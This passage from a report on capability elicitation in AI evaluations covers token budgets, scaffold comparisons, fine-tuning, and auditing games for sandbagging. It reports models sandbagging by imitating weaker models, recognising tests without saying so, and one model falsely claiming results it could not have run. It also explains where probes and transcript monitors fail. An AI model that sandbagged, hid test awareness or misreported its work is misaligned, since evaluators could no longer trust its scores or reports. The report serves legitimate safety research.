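| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
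| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because their budgets were already large. On Terminal-Bench, the new budget was less than 1.4 times the old one, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the coding benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, grew more than 600-fold with almost no benefit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

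An evaluator can't know in advance whether more tokens will keep raising a benchmark score. The practical solution is to plot the score against tokens used and see whether it is still rising at the end. If using more tokens barely changes the score, METR (2026) considers it fine to report the raw figure. Otherwise, the measure has to take token use into account.

### The AI Security Institute's checklist

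The AI Security Institute published a three-part checklist for elicitation experiments in July 2025. The institute wanted experiments by its teams working on cybersecurity, autonomous systems and criminal misuse to be easier to reproduce and compare.

Under the part on scientific rigour, researchers should set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They should also keep test answers from leaking into the elicitation and deal with differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they test on. Under the part on sharing knowledge, they should report results in a consistent format and include negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The part on craftsmanship covers prompts and scaffolds. Researchers should fix egregious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help, including *chain-of-thought*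 prompting (asking the model to reason step by step).

The Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A checklist can ensure that researchers set a baseline or try chain-of-thought prompting, but they still have to work out for themselves how to get a particular model past a particular obstacle. The Institute treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as evolving norms, and set up a working group to coordinate them. A good test of the checklist would be to give the same model to two similar teams, have only one team use the checklist, and compare the model's scores.

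The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets, drawing on the Institute's protocol. Evaluators use 2 to 5 tasks for informal exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The Network calls tuning on this last set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

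Following this advice can make the final score less precise. Evaluators with a benchmark of 100 tasks might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final measurement. With a score near 50% on 24 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points, so they couldn't reliably detect a 10-point improvement from better elicitation. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more. With a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on a different set of similar tasks and keep most of the benchmark for the final score.

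### Where the figure of 5 to 20 comes from

The Institute's claim that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation probably comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023). That paper reviewed published techniques for improving finished models and gave the same figures.

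Davidson and colleagues converted gains on very different benchmarks into a common unit so that they could compare them. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need *C′* to reach the same score, the technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is *C′/C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

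Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Many of the estimates are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results. They did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

Their review also includes techniques that an outside evaluator cannot use, such as Toolformer and several others that needed fine-tuning. Among those that needed only prompts or a scaffold, chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Showing the model a few solved examples had a gain above 26 on one set of language tests, but a smaller gain on others. One agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on short programming problems, at about 80 times the running cost.

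These gains apply only to particular kinds of task, while extra training tends to improve a model more generally. The results also all date from 2023 or earlier. Many current models reason step by step without being asked, so evaluators now get some of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting automatically. The figure is decent evidence that elicitation mattered a great deal for the models of 2023, but evaluators can't use it to work out how far to adjust a score measured today.

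### How much the scaffold changes the score

Starace ran the most direct recent test in May 2026, using GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace tested five models on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds: ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

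A software defect ended 314 attempts without an answer, because Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's own published software couldn't read. METR would class these as spurious failures. All of them involved Anthropic models in the two scaffolds more elaborate than ReAct. On the harder questions, the defect hid part of those scaffolds' advantage. The gap between the best and worst scaffold for Opus 4.7 is 14 points if the affected attempts count as wrong and 28 if they are left out. On the easier questions, where Opus did well in ReAct, the defect created most of the apparent gap, which is 13 points if the affected attempts count as wrong and 3 if they are left out.

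The 28 may be somewhat too high. The defect tended to appear after the scaffold had removed earlier web addresses from a long record, and long attempts are probably more common on hard questions. Leaving them out may therefore flatter the elaborate scaffolds. Here are the scores on the harder questions without the affected attempts, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap with identical tools |
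|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

The last column matters because ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate step by step, while the other two scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the tools and the loop together, as Starace acknowledges. The two scaffolds with identical tools differed by only about 1 point for Opus, so the browser may account for much of Opus's 28-point gap. Haiku scored half as much when it planned once and then executed the plan as it did with Planner-Actor-Rater, so the loop itself clearly mattered for that model.

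Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have replaced some of that reasoning, in which case the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on. The prompts also differed. For example, the planner in the planner-then-executor scaffold had to restate the required answer format, and some of the gain may come from that reminder. So 28 points is a fair indication of how much the whole set-up can matter, but the loop's own contribution can't be estimated well from it.

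In February 2026, METR found little evidence that specialised coding agents outperform its own general scaffolds. Critics had suspected that METR's time horizons were too low because it used these scaffolds instead of the agents that people actually use. METR compared Claude Code with its ReAct scaffold for Opus 4.5, and Codex with its Triframe scaffold for GPT-5. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

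METR took some care to give the commercial agents a fair chance. It read transcripts where they had done unusually badly and rescored some correct answers that its program had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. It initially gave Opus 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. Because Opus still seemed to be improving in Claude Code, METR raised Opus's budget there to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

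The transcripts suggest that the commercial agents had no advantage because they are mostly meant for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Opus in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

The largest gap comes from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold. The best public entry known to use the same model scored 62.2%. But the simple scaffold was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, while the leading entries typically used more computation and prompts written specifically for the benchmark. The 29-point gap therefore reflects several kinds of elicitation,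 including some that wouldn't help with other software tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026 with low and high elicitation. They expected a gap of 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only 11 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. They attributed the smaller gap to far fewer people having worked on improving Cybench scores. If so, a small gap between ordinary and record scores may only mean that nobody has tried very hard to raise them. This is worrying for private safety tests that only one team has worked on.

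### Why the studies disagree

It's not surprising that METR found the smallest difference, because it compared two competent scaffolds and gave both broadly the same tools for running commands, editing files and seeing the results. Pimpale and colleagues compared a deliberately plain scaffold with the winner of a public competition. Starace compared scaffolds with different tools and no built-in reasoning, on questions that often depend on finding the right web page.

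METR's time horizon estimates also have wide margins of error, so its test could have missed a moderate difference. The result still makes a very large difference unlikely for these two models on METR's tasks.

These results suggest that improving a scaffold has steeply diminishing returns. Fixing one that lacks a good search tool or runs out of tokens can add 20 or 30 points, while replacing a decent scaffold with a famous one may add nothing. If so, the most valuable skill is noticing when a set-up is bad, and evaluators don't need to invent a clever new loop for every model. But the evidence is still thin, because no study has given several teams the same model, tools and budget and compared their results.

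### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

A poor set-up would do less harm if it lowered every model's score equally, since the ranking would still be right. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations to test whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks could predict the full results, because running a full benchmark is expensive. The finding that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change may seem to show that a poor set-up affects all models equally, but the study tested a different question.

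The best method put about 90% of pairs in the right order, even for scaffolds that had played no part in choosing the tasks. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse. Each item in these rankings was a particular model in a particular scaffold. The study therefore shows that a short test can put such combinations in roughly the same order as a long one, but not that model A will still beat model B when both move to a new scaffold.

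In Starace's results, the ranking of models sometimes changed with the scaffold. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7 points in ReAct but lost by 4 in planner-then-executor. Opus trailed Gemini by 14 points in ReAct but led by 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater. Someone who compared these models in only one scaffold could easily have chosen the wrong one.

Ndzomga's method could still reduce the number of task runs needed for elicitation. It keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%. An evaluator could use the shorter test to compare a dozen scaffolds and then run the best one on the full set. The final run should include the hardest tasks, which the filter removes because almost no earlier agent solved them.

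### Whether the skill matters less as models improve

Better models might need less help. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report spending around two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave o1 a slightly different scaffold because it seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. All the other models used existing scaffolds with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound and say that proper elicitation can make a very large difference.

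This uneven effort could distort the trend as well as the individual scores. If evaluators tune a scaffold carefully for older models and then reuse it for newer ones, they may underestimate how fast models are improving. METR's later comparison with Codex and Claude Code is some evidence that its general scaffolds haven't fallen far behind, but it doesn't show what another three weeks of work on a new model would achieve.

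Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but rejected the prediction because Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap on the harder questions. That gap depends on the comparison with ReAct, which has different tools. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the difference shrinks from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, much as Starace predicted. Gemini's 11-point difference fits the prediction less well. The results probably mean that strong models often plan and check their work well enough without an elaborate loop, but that this varies between developers, and that even a strong model can't make up for a bad tool.

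Budgets seem to be getting more important. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the recent trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same limit each year for consistency may therefore miss much of the recent progress.

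Evaluators can often afford to spend more. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. But costs rise quickly on long tasks. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens while rebuilding an existing program, which would have taken an engineer weeks. At that price, few evaluators can afford to try ten prompts and three scaffolds, so they have to tune the set-up on shorter tasks and hope it still works on long ones.

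## Fine-tuning and reading model internals

Prompts, tools and scaffolds change what a model receives without changing the model itself. This is enough for most tasks, but it may not be if the model refuses to answer, has never learned the task's format, recognises that it is being tested, or underperforms on purpose. In those cases, an evaluator who has the weights can train the model further or examine its internal computations as it runs. Both methods require skills that someone very good at prompting may not have.

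### When prompting falls short

Refusals are usually the easiest obstacle to remove. Anthropic keeps a *helpful-only* version of its models, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using this version for automated tests on chemical and biological weapons, which the ordinary version tends to refuse. Evaluators without such a version can fine-tune the refusals away, but they must then check that the model is performing as well as it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that training aimed only at explicit refusals could produce a model that answers but quietly underperforms.

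A model may also be able to do a task without having learned how to present the result. This is common in *pretrained* models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained Llama models often did no better than guessing on three benchmarks, even with a highly optimised prompt. Fine-tuning them on labels they generated themselves, without human supervision, raised their scores well above chance. To judge whether a low score reflects a missing skill or an unfamiliar format, an evaluator has to know what training the model has had.

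Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose are harder to evaluate. More tokens and better tools don't help if a model is deliberately underperforming, and its output may not show that it has recognised a test. The evaluator has to know which kinds of training remove deliberate underperformance and how to look for signs of test recognition in the model's activations.

### Fine-tuning step by step

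Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could repair faults like the one in Django, but the model has never used a command line. Fine-tuning would go roughly like this:

1. *Collect demonstrations.* These are full transcripts of successful repairs, from skilled people or a stronger model.
2. *Hold out tasks.* For the development and test sets, it's safer to hold out whole projects than single faults, because a model trained on one Django repair might pass another by remembering the code.
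3. *Train.* For each token in a demonstration, the training program checks what probability the model gave it, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The program can adjust all the weights, or leave them fixed and train a small add-on, most often with a method called LoRA.
4. *Decide when to stop.* With too few passes through the demonstrations, the model won't reach its best performance, and with too many it will memorise them. The evaluator scores the model on the development tasks after each pass and keeps the best version.
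5. *Draw a learning curve.* The evaluator repeats the training with 1, 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations, say, and plots the score on held-out tasks each time.

If the score jumps from 20% to 55% after four demonstrations and only reaches 57% after 64, the model could probably do the task already. If the score climbs slowly and is still rising at 64, the model may be learning something new, and more demonstrations would probably help. A score that stays at 20% is the hardest to interpret, because it could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the training went wrong.

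Fine-tuning can easily go wrong. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B an incentive to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, then tried to restore its performance by fine-tuning all its weights on a few correct demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 27% to an average of 64% over five trials, but the scores had a spread of about 19 points either way. An evaluator who trained the model only once could have got a score in the forties and mistaken it for the model's limit.

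### Elicitation or teaching?

Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already had, or teach it a new one. The difference matters because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to unlock an existing ability, while teaching a new one usually takes more of both. In one experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the moves they had seen. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well those models could play before training.

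Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling the two apart by measuring how much useful information the model absorbs from its training examples. Their measure is based on the *loss*, which is how much the right answer surprises the model. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to that answer. A model that gives the right answer a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it a 93% chance has a loss of about 0.1 bits. The *excess description length* is

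EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model first trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the total surprise on the first pass through the data. Subtracting *n* × *L* removes the surprise that would remain even after training, so the difference is what the model has learned that also helps on new examples.

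Two models that answer yes-or-no questions might both start by guessing, then both reach a loss of 0.1 bits on new questions after 100 examples.

- The first model has a loss of 1 bit on the first example, 0.5 on the second and 0.1 on the other 98. The total is 11.3 bits, so its EDL is 11.3 − 10 = 1.3 bits.
- The second model has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first 40 examples, 0.5 on each of the next 40 and 0.1 on the last 20. The total is 62 bits, so its EDL is 62 − 10 = 52 bits.

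The two models match each other in performance both before and after training, but the second absorbed 40 times as much information from it. The second probably learned a new skill, while the first only learned which of its existing skills to use.

The evaluator can also compare training sets of different sizes. The first model would absorb its 1.3 bits within 10 examples, so its EDL would be 0.13 bits per example with 10 examples and 0.013 with 100. The second model would still be guessing after 10 examples, so its EDL would be zero, but with 100 examples it would be 0.52 bits per example. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily when training elicits an ability, and to rise at first when training teaches one.

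A companion study reportedly found these patterns in Llama and Qwen models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In that study, teaching a model multiplication first made training on a later task look like elicitation instead of teaching, and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence for the measure, because the experimenters knew which models already had the skill.

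The measure depends on the training method, so an evaluator can only compare models trained in the same way. A model also absorbs information when it learns the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself. Their analysis covers training on demonstrations but not *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards. Many real results will probably fall between the two patterns, and the evaluator will still have to use judgement in those cases.

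### Can a fine-tuned score be an upper bound?

In safety testing, evaluators would like to say that a model could do no better than its score after fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can establish upper bounds at all, but fine-tuning does at least support a conditional argument for one:

1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it would also hold back on the training tasks.
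2. Holding back during training raises the loss or lowers the reward.
3. Training removes behaviour that raises the loss or lowers the reward.
4. People will use the model under conditions like those the evaluators assumed.
5. So the fine-tuned model does about as well on the test tasks as the original model ever would in use, or better.

The first premise can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five, and the model holds back on only one of the ten. Half the time that task will be in the test set, and the training may not stop the model from holding back on it. Evaluators could make the training tasks more like the test tasks, but then they are more likely to teach the model the skill they are testing. If they want an upper bound, that's usually the better mistake, since it can only make the model look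 more dangerous than it is.

The second premise depends on the people who write the demonstrations or grade the work. If the demonstrators can't do the task as well as the model can, training the model to imitate them may lower its score. If the graders can't tell the model's best work from mediocre work, training won't penalize it for holding back. Subject expertise therefore matters in fine-tuning too, especially where models are better than people.

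The third premise is plausible for simple habits. A small amount of training can remove refusals, and a model might learn to stop holding back just as easily. But a handful of demonstrations may not be enough, and a behaviour that appears on one task in a thousand barely affects the average loss. In reinforcement learning, rewards can only strengthen approaches that the model tries. Some abilities may develop only over very long tasks, which are hard to include in training.

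The fourth premise becomes less true over time because scaffolds and training methods improve. A bound from January may be wrong by June. A developer that controls access to its model can repeat the evaluation, but once the weights are public, it can't withdraw them if the new result is worse.

Even if all four premises hold, the bound covers only the test tasks, not the harm they stand in for.

### Fine-tuning without human answers

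Wen and colleagues tried to solve the problem of weak demonstrators by having the model label its own training data. Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It maximises

U = α × P − I,

where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts logical contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

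The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises, and occasionally if *U* falls, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The experimenters then fine-tune the model on the result.

In one test, the model had to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. Wen and colleagues estimated that people get this right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% without any human labels, as accurate as when it was trained on the true answers. Training it on the human labels would have hidden much of what it could do.

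The method failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible for it. They decided that poems mentioning the sun were better than others but didn't tell the model, and it did no better than guessing. So the method can bring out a concept that already stands out to the model, but not an arbitrary one that only the evaluator knows. It also works mainly on tasks where the model chooses between answers, so it can't yet replace demonstrations of a long software repair.

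### The auditing game

It's hard to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything an ordinary model can do, because nobody knows the model's true ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this by training *password-locked* models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Experimenters can measure such a model's true ability by supplying the password, and then see how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password. Fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations worked well and has since become the most common remedy for incomplete elicitation.

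Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, set a harder test in 2025. One team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. The other team, the auditors, had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was.

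In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
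| Oak | Sandbagger that underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, they even concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so their confidence figures are probably exaggerated, but they were clearly looking in the wrong places.

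Reading transcripts misled the auditors badly. Cedar's mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, while the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. One AI tool reported that Baobab might be aiming for 50% accuracy because it scored 49.9%. The auditors suspected Yew largely because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

Prompting did little better. The auditors tried sixteen system prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model. Harmless models often improved as much as Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. Prompting did help identify Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 points.

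The auditors also used *probes*, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations. They told a model to play an honest character and then a dishonest one, recorded its activations in each role, and found the direction that best separated the two sets. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes the usual way to score a text with such a direction, which is to multiply each token's activation by the direction and average the results. For example, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which contain thousands of numbers.

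Using probes well takes people who can choose a suitable comparison and recognise when a probe has failed. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied set. On Oak, the auditors checked the probe by telling the model to underperform. The deception score didn't rise, so they rightly ignored it.

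Training on a single correct demonstration was the most successful method. It raised Cedar's performance above the level reached with the password, and a later test showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points. The auditors had run out of time to try it on Oak or Yew. It would probably have shown that Yew was not sandbagging. Training on demonstrations of other tasks worked for Cedar but not for Oak, which is expected because Oak held back on only one kind of task. Training against refusals did not recover any hidden performance from Cedar or Oak, the two sandbagging models.

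Single-demonstration training was less reliable for identifying which models were sandbagging. It raised the score of Baobab, which was not sandbagging, by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Oak gained 35 points, far more than the 13 points its password unlocked, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging. This is mostly good for a capability evaluation, since evaluators want the model's best score and can get it without determining why the first score was low.

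Taylor and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the largest gain on the evaluation itself, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. The study also used only ten models, five of them from a trial game, and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate how often any method would work.

### No method wins everywhere

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in how a model's parts work together. A language model contains many *attention heads*, small components that move information between tokens. The experimenters gave four open models 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer incorrectly. They recorded each head's output and linked the pairs of heads whose outputs varied together most strongly. They sorted the heads into groups that were closely linked when the model answered honestly.

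Attention heads had fewer links within their groups when the models were sandbagging, in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

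The experimenters also trained small adjustments to the selected heads, using the same number of demonstrations as ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, this raised average accuracy to 70%, compared with 64% for full fine-tuning, and reduced the spread between trials from 19 points to about 1.

The results were less clear on models with hiding trained into their weights. These came from Hofstätter and colleagues, who compared elicitation techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used password-locked models and also *circuit-broken* ones, whose training disrupts the activations needed for particular tasks. Niyigaba and colleagues measured these accuracies on versions of the Mistral model from before and after its training to follow instructions ("base" and "instruct"):

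| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
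| Training selected heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Ordinary prompting matched or beat the new method on the password-locked models. But on the circuit-broken base model, five solved examples recovered less than half as much performance as full fine-tuning. Adding noise failed on all four. An evaluator who relied on one method could have missed half the performance that another would have found. It's safer to try several methods and take the best result, using a separate test set to check that it wasn't luck.

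Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, given that a single demonstration was enough in the auditing game. The two studies used different models, tasks and training procedures, so it's unclear which difference mattered. But the results show that fine-tuning can fail to elicit a hidden ability even when a simple prompt succeeds.

### Do real models hide abilities?

Models trained to sandbag could be harder or easier to deal with than models that sandbag on their own. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning. But a password lock may be unusually easy to train away, and elicitation might work less well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

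Niyigaba and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models sandbagged in artificial scenarios without being told to. But Anthropic found almost no sign of sandbagging when it checked Mythos 5.1 on tests of dangerous capabilities. It used a grader model to score 500 transcripts from the weapons tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests for sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10.

This is only modest reassurance, because reading transcripts failed on Cedar. If Mythos 5.1 had imitated a weaker model as well as Cedar did, the grader would probably have missed it. The check is better evidence against obvious sandbagging, such as a model discussing its plan to fail or making absurd mistakes.

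Real underperformance might also have nothing to do with a model's intentions. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause it by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppressing it. Password-locked models are probably a fairly good stand-in for that case, since in both cases training has hidden an ability without removing it. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations from the test itself is worth trying whatever the cause.

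### Looking inside for test recognition

Developers used to learn that a model had recognised a test mainly from its written reasoning. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from three families of tests of harmful behaviour for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often said it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the tests when it didn't say so. These tests measured propensity, but the same problem could affect a capability score if a model tries less hard when it thinks it is being tested.

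By June 2026, Anthropic was also examining model internals. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that the model's reasoning about grading was significant and didn't always appear in its text.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns the activation at one token into a description in ordinary words. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from the model's written output. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

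In one simulated conversation, the model supported a user who had become very dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to a scored exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have noticed this late or not at all.

In another case, which is easier to check, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version had won decisively in its runs. The transcript alone proves that this report was false, because the model had no tools for running code. The descriptions also suggest that the model knew it was inventing the result, which is hard to learn from the transcript.

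These examples don't show how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The activations also came from an early version of the model. The descriptions of them may be wrong, so it helps when something else in the transcript supports them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises an earlier card for relying on written reasoning and on evaluators from the same family of models, which might share the tested model's blind spots. Reading activations reduces the reliance on written reasoning, but the investigator for Mythos 5.1 was still a Claude model.

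Checking with probes takes fewer resources, but probes can be unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests how well ten probes predict when a purpose-built model will produce a particular marker. It reports AUC scores, which give the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best probe had a median of 0.66 across four benchmarks. Another scored 0.93 on one benchmark but about 0.49 overall. An evaluator who had tested it only on that benchmark would have trusted it far too much.

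Evaluators can also change the activations and see what happens. In *activation steering*, they find a direction associated with test recognition and add or subtract it while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × c × v,

where *v* is the direction, *c* is the typical size of an activation in that layer, and *α* sets the strength. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to six open models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering made a small Llama model worse at distinguishing tests from real use. Adding random directions of the same size didn't have this effect, so it was specific to the chosen direction. But steering also lowered the model's general accuracy somewhat.

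That side effect matters when evaluators use steering to check a capability score. If the score rises when they suppress test recognition, the model may have been holding back. If it falls slightly, the steering may have damaged the model, and the evaluators have learned little about whether it was holding back. They should also repeat the test while steering in random directions, because changes unrelated to test recognition sometimes raise scores, as the Bible verses did in the auditing game.

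## Subject expertise in writing tasks and judging answers

An evaluator can get a model's best performance and still report the wrong score if the answer key is wrong. A machine-learning engineer can see that a model keeps giving one answer to a physics problem while the key gives another, but working out which is right takes a physicist, often one who specializes in the relevant branch.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much subject expertise matters. Faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, audited six well-known benchmarks, with each person checking problems from their own subfield. In the three benchmarks that reuse published exercises and exam questions, they examined 152 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have failed on every attempt, and attributed only 4 of the failures to the model. In the other 148, they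 found a faulty problem, a wrong answer key or a correct answer that the grading program had rejected.

Some of these errors take little physics to spot. One problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight *P*. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero. A programmer could fix this grading error. Other problems had flaws that only a physicist would notice, such as omitting a boundary condition needed to determine a single answer.

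The other three benchmarks contain original questions by specialists. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of condensed matter, and CritPt covers research-level physics more broadly. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose on all three:

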